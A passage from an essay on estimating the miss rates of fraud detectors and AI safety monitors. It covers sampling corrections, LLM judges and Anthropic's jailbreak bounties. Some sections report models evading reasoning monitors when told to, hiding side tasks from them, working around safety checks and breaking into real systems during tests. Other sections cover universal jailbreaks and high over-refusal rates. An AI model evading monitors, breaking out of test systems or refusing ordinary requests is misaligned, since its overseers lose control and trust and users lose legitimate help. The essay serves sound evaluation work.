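The first row is more relevant to missed fraud. A classifier trained only on payments that investigators had checked was good at choosing alerts but the worst at ranking payments in general. It had learned to tell fraud from other suspicious payments, and most payments aren't suspicious.

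The standard way to correct a biased sample is to give more weight to the kinds of cases it under-represents. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the investigators' labels, and precision fell from 73% to 68% on the larger set and from 73% to 59% on the smaller one. They think it failed because the payments most likely to be fraud were also the most likely to be checked, so the weighting reduced the influence of the cases most useful for training the classifier. Weighting worked when they picked the training cases at random from payments above €500.

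If investigators check only the 100 riskiest cards, every other card has no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for cards that are never sampled. Investigators therefore have to pick some of the cards they check at random.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that investigators would agree to random checks, since each one takes the place of a check on a risky payment. At a fraud rate of 0.24%, checking 100 random payments a day would find about one fraud every four days. Their best sliding-window classifier found about 37 fraudulent cards in every 100 it picked. Random checks would find much less fraud, but a bank that never makes them has to rely on victims to find the fraud it missed.

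### Letting some blocked payments through

Stripe had a related problem with blocked payments. In Manapat's account, a model scores each payment from 0 to 100, and Stripe blocks those above 50. A year after the first model went live, a new one trained in the same way did much worse, both in validation and in use. Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt but doesn't think that explains such a large drop. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the data for the second model lacked the fraud that the first had stopped.

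Stripe solved this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waiting to see which were fraudulent. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and Stripe lets 5% of those through. If 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraud, the full 100,000 should contain about 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds score below 50, the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 and misses 11%.

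A uniform 5% is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud and letting it through costs money. Stripe therefore lets through more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. To correct for this, it uses inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed payment counts as one divided by its chance of going through. The principle is the same as in importance sampling. Manapat works through four observed payments:

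| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Genuine |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

The fraudulent payments have a total weight of 6, and those scoring above 50 account for 5 of it, so the miss rate is 1/6, or 17%. On the same four payments, blocking above 62 would leave the miss rate at 17% and remove the false alarm, while blocking above 40 would catch all the fraud. Four payments are far too few for a real estimate, but with millions Stripe can compare any number of thresholds and models on one sample. It then has to avoid choosing a threshold or model that did best by luck, which is a risk with any test set used repeatedly.

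Large weights make the estimate unstable. Stripe tracked its results over a rolling 90 days, and the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very high weight entered or left the window. Suppose 10,000 frauds in 90 days score 100, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through. The estimate for this group has a 37% chance of being zero, because none goes through, and a 26% chance of being at least 20,000, because two or more do.

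Manapat also warns that payments aren't independent, because a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. The random decision should therefore apply to a whole checkout session. He suggests bootstrapping to get error bars. A bootstrap that draws single payments from a sample of sessions wrongly treats those payments as independent, just as one that draws single comparisons does in a fingerprint test.

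This method shows how much fraud the blocks stop, but the count of 10,000 frauds below the threshold still includes only those that victims reported. To find the others, someone has to look at accepted payments.

### A random audit of accepted payments

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments and flags 5,000, of which investigators confirm 2,000 as fraud. It then draws a random 10,000 of the 995,000 payments it didn't flag, checks them all and finds 3 frauds. Each payment in the sample stands for 99.5 unflagged ones, so the bank has missed about 3 × 99.5, or roughly 300, frauds. Its miss rate is

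300 ÷ (2,000 + 300) = 13%

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three frauds. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is about 0.62 to 8.77, which corresponds to 62 to 872 missed frauds and a miss rate of 3% to 30%. This interval is two-sided, unlike the upper bounds in earlier examples.

Even if the audit found no fraud in 10,000 payments, the Rule of 3 implies that the whole unflagged group could still contain about 300 frauds, which would give the same 13% miss rate. To find the 30 frauds that the Rule of 30 requires, the bank would have to check about 100,000 payments.

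Medical researchers faced this problem long before payment companies did. Doctors order a biopsy for most patients whose screening test is positive and for few of those whose test is negative. If a study includes only patients who had biopsies, the screening test seems to miss hardly any disease. The same mistake in the bank's audit would be to divide the 3 missed frauds by the 2,003 that investigators confirmed, giving a miss rate of 0.15%.

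The Begg-Greenes correction, which the statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published in 1983, avoids this by taking the fraud rate within each group from the checked cases and the size of each group from all cases:

Miss rate = P(unflagged) × P(fraud | unflagged) ÷ [P(unflagged) × P(fraud | unflagged) + P(flagged) × P(fraud | flagged)]

With the bank's numbers, this is (0.995 × 0.0003) ÷ (0.995 × 0.0003 + 0.005 × 0.4), which is 13% again. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer, with a weight of 1 for flagged payments and 99.5 for the others.

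The correction works only if, within each group, the choice of cases to check doesn't depend on whether they are fraud. Suppose the bank checked 10,000 unflagged payments that customers had complained about and found 200 frauds. Scaling that rate up to all unflagged payments would give an estimate of 19,900 missed frauds instead of 300. A doctor who orders biopsies for the sickest-looking patients among those who tested negative creates the same bias.

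### Sampling more at high scores

The bank can do better with the same 10,000 checks if missed fraud tends to score just below the threshold. Suppose it splits the unflagged payments into two bands by score:

| Band | Payments | Checked | Frauds found | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,500 | 37 | 8 | 296 |
| All lower scores | 975,000 | 7,500 | 0 | 130 | 0 |

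The estimated miss rate is still 13%, but it is now based on 37 frauds. A likelihood-based 95% interval, which contains the miss rates that fit the observed counts reasonably well, runs from about 10% to 22%. For the simple audit, the same method gives 4% to 28%.

The upper end is still 22% because finding no fraud in 7,500 low-scoring payments doesn't rule out a few hundred frauds in the other 967,500. Finding even one would have added 130 frauds to the estimate and raised the miss rate to nearly 18%.

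Putting all the checks in the top band is therefore a mistake. The estimate is most precise when each band's share of the checks is proportional to its size multiplied by the square root of its fraud rate. If the rates were 1.5% in the top band and 0.001% in the lower band, the lower band would get 56% of the checks even though it contains very little fraud. The bank has to guess the lower band's rate beforehand, and a guess of zero would give that band no checks.

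### When the reviewers make mistakes

So far the reviewers have always been right. Let f be their false positive rate, the share of genuine payments they call fraud, and m their own miss rate. If the true fraud rate is π, the share they call fraud is π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives the correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

π = (observed rate − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

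Suppose the reviewers in the simple audit wrongly call 1 genuine payment in 1,000 fraud and overlook 10% of real fraud. Among 10,000 payments with 3 frauds, they will report about 12.7 frauds on average, about 10 of which are genuine payments. If the bank doesn't correct for these errors, it will estimate about 1,260 missed frauds and a miss rate of 39%, three times the true rate.

If f and m are exactly right, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.03% from that average. But the bank has to estimate f. Suppose it tests the reviewers on 10,000 payments it knows are genuine, and they make 10 mistakes. The 95% range for f is then 0.05% to 0.18%. At the bottom of that range, the corrected estimate is about 870 missed frauds, and at the top it is negative. To estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, the bank would need to test the reviewers on about 384,000 genuine payments, far more than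 the audit covers.

A reviewer who correctly identifies 99.9% of genuine payments can still distort the estimate of missed fraud when fraud is rare. The sample contains more than 3,000 genuine payments for every fraud, so a 0.1% false positive rate produces, on average, more than three false positives per fraud. If fraud were common, the same reviewer would hardly distort the estimate.

False positives are easy to remove because the audit produces only about 13 suspected frauds, few enough for the bank to phone every cardholder. This is the same remedy as inspecting every apparent false match in a face recognition test.

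The fraud that reviewers overlook is harder to deal with. At m = 10%, it lowers the estimate by only a tenth. However, the bank probably measured m on ordinary fraud, while the audit looks for fraud the software has already missed. If reviewers rely on the same clues as the software, they may overlook much more than 10% of this fraud.

### Fraud limits in EU law

European regulators have built a rule around the measured fraud rate. EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, meaning at least two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of Regulation 2018/389, lets a payment provider skip this step for payments it judges to be low-risk, as long as its fraud rate is low enough. Its real-time analysis must also find no warning signs, such as malware or abnormal spending. European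 Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits:

| Payments up to | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For each type of remote payment, the fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments, over a rolling 90 days. Recovering the money doesn't reduce the rate, which covers payments that went through strong authentication as well as exempt ones. Some firms wanted to calculate a separate rate for each band of payment sizes. *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), describes considerable confusion about this. The regulation refers to an overall rate for each type of payment.

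A provider that exceeds a limit must immediately report this to its regulator and explain how it will lower the rate. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for that band. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence. Auditors check the calculation, and regulators can ask to see the method.

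These are strong incentives, but the rule doesn't measure how good the fraud detection is. A provider that misses 5% of fraud and one that misses half can both have a fraud rate of about 0.05%, if fraudsters account for 1% of the attempted value at the first and 0.1% at the second. Both may skip strong authentication on card payments up to €250. The formula also doesn't correct for fraud that victims report late or never, so a provider that looks harder for missed fraud risks losing its exemption.

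The EU is replacing these rules. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a deal in November 2025, and Parliament's economic committee approved it in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The new regulation wasn't yet law at the start of November because Parliament still had to hold its second reading.

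The compromise text from the Council of the EU keeps exemptions based on fraud risk but leaves the details to new technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. The standards must cover how to calculate fraud rates and what providers must report and have audited, and they could change the current percentages. The text also puts more pressure on providers to monitor payments. If a customer's provider can't show that both sides monitored a payment, the provider must refund it unless the customer acted fraudulently.

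### Auditing what an AI monitor didn't flag

An AI developer can audit unflagged conversations the same way. If its monitor flags 5,000 of a million conversations, reviewers confirm 2,000 of those as harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations contains 3 harmful ones, the estimated miss rate is again 13%, with the same wide range.

The developer needs the audit more than the bank does, because the developer gets nothing like a chargeback. Someone who loses data to an attacker usually doesn't know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone whose. But reviewers can read a blocked request, so the developer can find out what the user wanted without supplying the harmful answer. The text may not show whether the user meant harm, though, since a security tester and a thief can ask for the same code.

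Manapat's advice about sessions also applies to AI monitoring. If a user spreads a harmful task over many messages, a sample of single messages may contain nothing that looks wrong. The developer should sample whole conversations, or whole accounts if users split tasks across conversations.

Harmful conversations may also be much rarer than card fraud. If a monitor misses 10 harmful conversations in a million, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The audit would then show only that the monitor misses no more than about 300 in a million, and that limit may be too high to be useful.

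Sampling more heavily at high scores helps if the missed conversations nearly triggered the monitor. But a user who tests different wordings until one gets through may find one that scores very low. The developer could instead define the bands using information the monitor doesn't use, such as the account's age or a different model's classification, and still randomly sample everything else.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' result also matters for retraining. If a developer updates a monitor only with conversations that it flagged and reviewers labelled, the monitor will probably be good at sorting suspicious conversations but less good at judging the rest. A random audit adds some labelled examples of conversations the monitor didn't flag.

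### Correcting a language-model judge

A language model can read all 995,000 unflagged conversations, far more than people could. Using it as a judge removes most of the sampling error but adds the judge's own mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a Rogan-Gladen-type correction. They estimate the judge's two error rates from human-labelled items, and their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both those rates and the test data. They also propose a way to divide the human labels between the two error rates to narrow the final interval.

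Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, corrects the average directly. People label a random sample of n items, the judge labels all N, and the estimate is

(average of the judge's labels on all N items) + (average of human label − judge's label on the n items)

If the judge overestimates harm, the second term is negative and cancels the excess. The method requires accurate human labels but not an accurate judge. Apart from a small contribution from N, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the differences between the human and judge labels, divided by n. The method therefore helps when these differences vary less than the human labels do.

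Combining human labels with the judge's works well for common failures. Suppose 20% of items are harmful, and the judge misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Then 10,000 human labels combined with the judge's give an estimate about as precise as 26,000 human labels alone.

When harm is rare, prediction-powered inference can make the estimate less precise. In the audit where 0.03% of the unflagged conversations are harmful, suppose the judge misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The judge and the human labelers then disagree on about 0.1% of conversations, over three times the share that are harmful. With 10,000 human labels, the standard error of the estimated 300 misses is about 170 without the judge and about 320 with it. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is this noisy. In this example, the best weight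 lowers the standard error to about 155, which is only slightly better than ignoring the judge.

The judge is more useful here for choosing which conversations people read. It flags about 1,265 of the 995,000 conversations, and people can check all of these and confirm about 270 as harmful. They can use the remaining 8,735 checks for a random sample of what the judge passed. If that sample contains nothing harmful, the Rule of 3 puts the upper limit at about 340 more misses, with 95% confidence. The monitor's miss rate is then between 12% and 23%, compared with 3% to 30% from the simple audit for the same amount of human work. The random sample is essential because a judge that resembles the monitor may miss the same conversations.

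Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The saving is larger in the example with 20% harmful items, but the judge in that example is wrong only 6% of the time.

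*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two kinds of correction and derives conditions under which methods like prediction-powered inference are more precise than Rogan-Gladen corrections. But prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a random sample of the traffic it describes, so last month's labels may give the wrong estimate if harm has become more common since. A Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. If attackers have switched to a method the judge rarely detects, those rates have changed too, and the developer needs new human labels for either correction.

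## How AI developers report what their monitors miss

The fullest public account of what AI monitors miss is in two Anthropic papers on the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with weapons. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that Anthropic commissioned or generated, so it is more like a laboratory test of a fingerprint reader with fake fingers than a bank's audit of the payments it accepted.

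### Two classifiers and a list of rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. Software then translated and rephrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks to make the training data more varied.

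One classifier reads the user's message. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Either classifier can block an exchange by itself.

The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They reason that a novice building a weapon would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which ones were wrong. That is plausible, but it means the paper's main result doesn't count individual misses. A classifier can let through a lot of harmful text without allowing a universal jailbreak.

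### What the bug bounty found

Anthropic used the security company HackerOne to invite 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants had to find one jailbreak that got the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average.

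About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

None of the 183 people found a universal jailbreak. By the Rule of 3, up to 1.6% of similar people could still find one with similar effort, at 95% confidence. Counted in hours, the result is compatible with as many as one discovery every 1,600 hours of work, or every 1,100 if the true total of hours was at the bottom of the interval. This calculation assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, although attackers learn as they go. The result is reassuring about a lone amateur but much less so about thousands of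 people, because once one of them succeeds, the others can copy the jailbreak.

The bounty was in some ways easier than real life, because Anthropic described the system's architecture to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit. But it paid out at half the detail, so participants had no financial reason to look for anything better.

The biggest qualification is the false alarm rate. This version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is impractically high. A looser threshold would presumably have let more attacks through, but the bounty can't show how many.

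The grading was also imperfect. Many of the best-scoring reports contained questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, or very long answers that earned points through volume. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The results also depended on the choice of questions. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. The same people might have found a universal jailbreak if all ten questions had been easier.

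A programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report at first appear to answer everything. Testing the classifier alone would not have found the error.

### Two attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain harmful content from the whole system. It resembles the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) in biometrics, because an attack has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own training to refuse. Sharma and colleagues measured it on a random tenth of the queries from the bounty:

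| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
| Same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| Same model with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The success rate in the first row is surprisingly low for a model with no safeguards because participants had changed many questions so much that even an unguarded model gave no harmful answer. These queries make the system look better because they fail with or without the classifiers. Among queries that would work on an unguarded model, the success rate with both classifiers is about 0.5/16, or 3%, assuming the attacks that succeeded with the classifiers would also have succeeded without them.

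For the paper's other main test, the researchers removed ineffective attacks beforehand. The test used 5,681 automatically generated attacks that asked ten questions about chemical weapons, built from techniques and text changes that the researchers had held out when augmenting the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time when classifiers were added.

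Most of the tenfold difference between that 5% and the 0.5% above disappears once both tests leave out attacks that couldn't have worked. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the two tests used different classifiers, rules, questions, attacks and definitions of success. The automated test counted an answer as a success if it covered a quarter of the expected topics, provided that at least two of these were harmful.

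The researchers give 95% intervals that treat the attacks as independent. At a 5% success rate, the interval extends about 0.6 percentage points either way. But each question has nearly 570 attacks, and if the results of attacks on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to roughly 4 points either way.

The classifiers in this second test were much more practical. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The exact 95% interval for that count is 0.23 to 0.59 points. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, as expected when most of the random conversations are harmless and easy to classify.

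The two main results describe different systems, though readers can easily mistake them for one. The system that survived thousands of hours of attack in the bounty refused 44% of traffic. The bounty's participants never attacked the other system, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to connect the bounty to real harm. They modelled a weapons project as a series of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, matching the best participant's six out of ten. With 20 independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is about 0.004%. The researchers call the model illustrative, and its result shouldn't be relied on heavily. The steps may well not be independent, and an attacker stuck on one can try another jailbreak or look for the answer in a library.

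### The successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put more practical systems through the same kind of bounty, now with eight questions. They compared four designs:

- The last-generation system has separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025.
- The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question.
- The two-stage cascade has a cheap classifier that reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one.
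- The production-grade system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, and then averages the two scores for suspicious exchanges.

The main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions at half the unguarded model's detail. The last two columns below convert the counts to rates per million queries and add exact 95% intervals, which assume that discoveries are independent:

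| System | Traffic refused | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Production-grade | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last system as the most robust of the four, which may be true, but the vulnerability counts are weak evidence for it. If the last-generation and production-grade systems were equally vulnerable, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two would split at least this favourably about 15% of the time. The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems guarded, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments before testing the cascade.

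Queries are an odd denominator because a participant may send thousands of slight variations on one idea, and a jailbreak that works will usually work again. A rate of five per million queries therefore doesn't mean that a harmful request has a five-in-a-million chance of getting through. A vulnerability is more like an attack species, and the important measure is how much work it takes to find one.

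Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the production-grade system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At 95% confidence, these results are compatible with high-risk vulnerabilities being found as often as once every 370 hours and universal jailbreaks as often as once every 580. The second figure is a weaker bound than the one from the 2025 bounty because participants put in fewer hours, but it is more informative because it applies to a system that people could actually use.

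In 2025, no one found a universal jailbreak for the version of the older design that refused 44% of traffic. On the last-generation system, set to a usable threshold, participants found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each. These got the system to answer every question in half as much detail as the unguarded model.

The result for the two-stage cascade shows that a bounty can miss attacks that other experts find. Bounty participants found no attack that made the system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Classifiers that stop nearly all known attacks generally do much worse against skilled attackers who adapt to them. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI also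 attacked versions of the system, but the main text doesn't attribute any results to them.

A successful attack doesn't always give the attacker the model's full abilities. In a test on Claude Opus 4, two attacks similar to those that had beaten the older classifiers cut its accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Counting every miss equally leaves out this loss of accuracy. Still, the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

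### What the live traffic shows

Anthropic ran the production-grade system on live traffic throughout December 2025 in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but its own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, a baseline against which refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less.

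Strictly, 0.05% is a flag rate, not a false alarm rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful queries are rare enough. The figure doesn't measure how many of the other 99.95% of queries were harmful.

A shadow run is a good opportunity to measure the miss rate, because the classifier doesn't cut answers short and reviewers can read the model's full answers. Reviewers could have estimated the rate from a random sample of unflagged queries, as a bank does, but the paper's main text reports no such audit.

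The paper does report a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teamers whose work the researchers hadn't used for training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Combining the probe with a separate classifier did better, and their scores were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the same attacks, which favours it slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well. They also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already reached the user.

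The table sets the main tests side by side. "Not stated" means that the paper's main text doesn't give the information:

| | Sharma and colleagues, bounty | Sharma and colleagues, generated attacks | Cunningham and colleagues, bounty | Cunningham and colleagues, stored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Input and output classifiers | Smaller input and output classifiers | Production-grade system | Probe alone |
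| Harmful items | 113 reports on ten questions | 5,681 attacks on ten questions | About 198,000 attempts on eight questions | About 7,000 exchanges |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% succeeded | One high-risk vulnerability | About 1.4% succeeded |
| False alarms | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 points more refusals | 0.05% of traffic flagged | Set to 0.1% on WildChat |
| Interval for the result | Not stated | 95%, assuming independence | Not stated | Not stated |
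| Results by attack family | Not stated, but given by question | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Results by language | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attackers' time | About 4,720 hours | None, fixed attacks | About 1,736 hours | None, fixed attacks |
| Audit of unflagged traffic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Claims about newer models

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic's strongest models are now two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The decision to sell the model widely therefore depends heavily on how well Fable's safeguards work.

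Several public statements about these safeguards are hard to convert into a miss rate. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. How informative that result is depends on how many people looked, for how long and with what skill. The summary also says that the classifiers keep a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, so they will continue to block some harmless work.

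In July, Anthropic said that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The technique had prompted US export controls. Five misses in 1,000 independent attempts would give a block rate of 99.5%, but the upper bound on the miss rate would be just over 1%, so the true block rate could still be slightly below 99%. Anthropic's figure also covers only one technique, just as a fingerprint sensor's test result may cover only one type of fake finger.

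Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed a 55% drop in blocked requests. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are no weaker than the previous model's, but the drop alone can't confirm that. Suppose the older classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The newer one would block 450, which might include all 100 harmful requests or only 50. To find out which, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same harmful requests.

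Safeguards that are only as strong as before may not be enough for the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development.

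It would help to know in advance what result counts as good enough, as a vendor does in a FIDO test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological capability, asking what higher number would have crossed the company's threshold.

OpenAI also compares its new models with earlier ones. It says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from red-teamers, and refuses fewer harmless requests. The drop in refusals shows that the model did not simply become stricter. But this comparison measures the model's own answers rather than a monitor's misses, and results on requests chosen for their difficulty can't be applied directly to ordinary traffic.

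### Searching old records

Developers also look back through stored transcripts. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding known cases again is a sensible check on a search, but a search that caught all four incidents could still miss up to 53% of such cases, at 95% confidence, even if the incidents were independent. They probably were not, because all four happened in tests built by the same outside company. The second stage also couldn't catch what the first missed, since Claude never reviewed transcripts in which the first scan found no sign of internet access.

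OpenAI similarly believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If so, the result is useful for deciding what to fix. As a measurement of the miss rate, it is one success in one trial, which gives an upper bound of 95%.

Live monitoring has the opposite problem, because it counts only what the monitor caught. Anthropic reports in its card for Fable 5.1 that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitor catches half of such cases, the true rate is twice the recorded one. To interpret the 0.01%, a reader needs the results in a separate section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on evaluating the automated monitors that review internal use after the fact.

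### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a way to score such monitors in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. Their basic measure multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it leaves alone:

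Score = (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. The researchers found that most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Reading the reasoning worked better than reading only the actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

The score avoids the problem of quoting a miss rate without its false alarm rate, but very different monitors can get the same score. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.81, as does one that catches 81% and flags no harmless ones. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, the first catches 90 and raises about 100,000 false alarms, while the second catches 81 and raises none. The second is far more practical for rare harms, so readers need both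 rates as well as the score.

Results can be very different when a model tries to evade its monitor. The news site Forkast reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, a miss rate above 89%. Another test measured how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Astra scored 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning (Gonzales, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*).

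Instructing the model to evade a monitor is like testing a fingerprint sensor with fake fingers. The test measures how well the monitor detects deliberate evasion, but not how often Astra would attempt it without instructions. The result is still alarming for anyone who relies on that monitor alone. A second monitor that checks the model's actions might catch much of what the first one misses.

OpenAI has been fairly candid about these limits. A change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and tells readers to consider the results alongside remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model recognizes when it is being tested. Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 has a similar warning. The model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling its reasoning and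 completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Why developers withhold detail

Developers most often leave information out because it would help attackers. Sharma and colleagues omit some details of their method "to preserve system security". A table of miss rates by attack family would be especially useful to an attacker, because it would show which kinds of attack to try first.

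Anthropic has also argued that secrecy reduces false alarms. It first released Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible ones are easier to work around, so they have to cover more and will block more harmless requests. Anthropic nevertheless apologised, called invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible.

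Test items can also be dangerous, because a convincing question about making a weapon, with a list of the facts a good answer should contain, is partly a set of instructions. For the 2025 bounty, Anthropic chose questions that would not give away hazardous information, though these may differ somewhat from the questions a real attacker would ask.

These are good reasons for withholding prompts, grading lists and the attack families the monitor handles worst, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of independent scenarios, the false alarm rate or the width of an interval, which would help an attacker very little. Anthropic's own conduct suggests that it considers some disclosure acceptable. It described the 2025 architecture to everyone in the bounty, and the 2026 paper includes the weights with which the production-grade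 system combines its two scores.

Developers can share some information with outsiders without publishing it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts whose access is similar to an employee's. They could check a breakdown by attack family that would be risky to publish, although readers would then have to trust the evaluators' summary.

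## Which practices carry over to AI monitors

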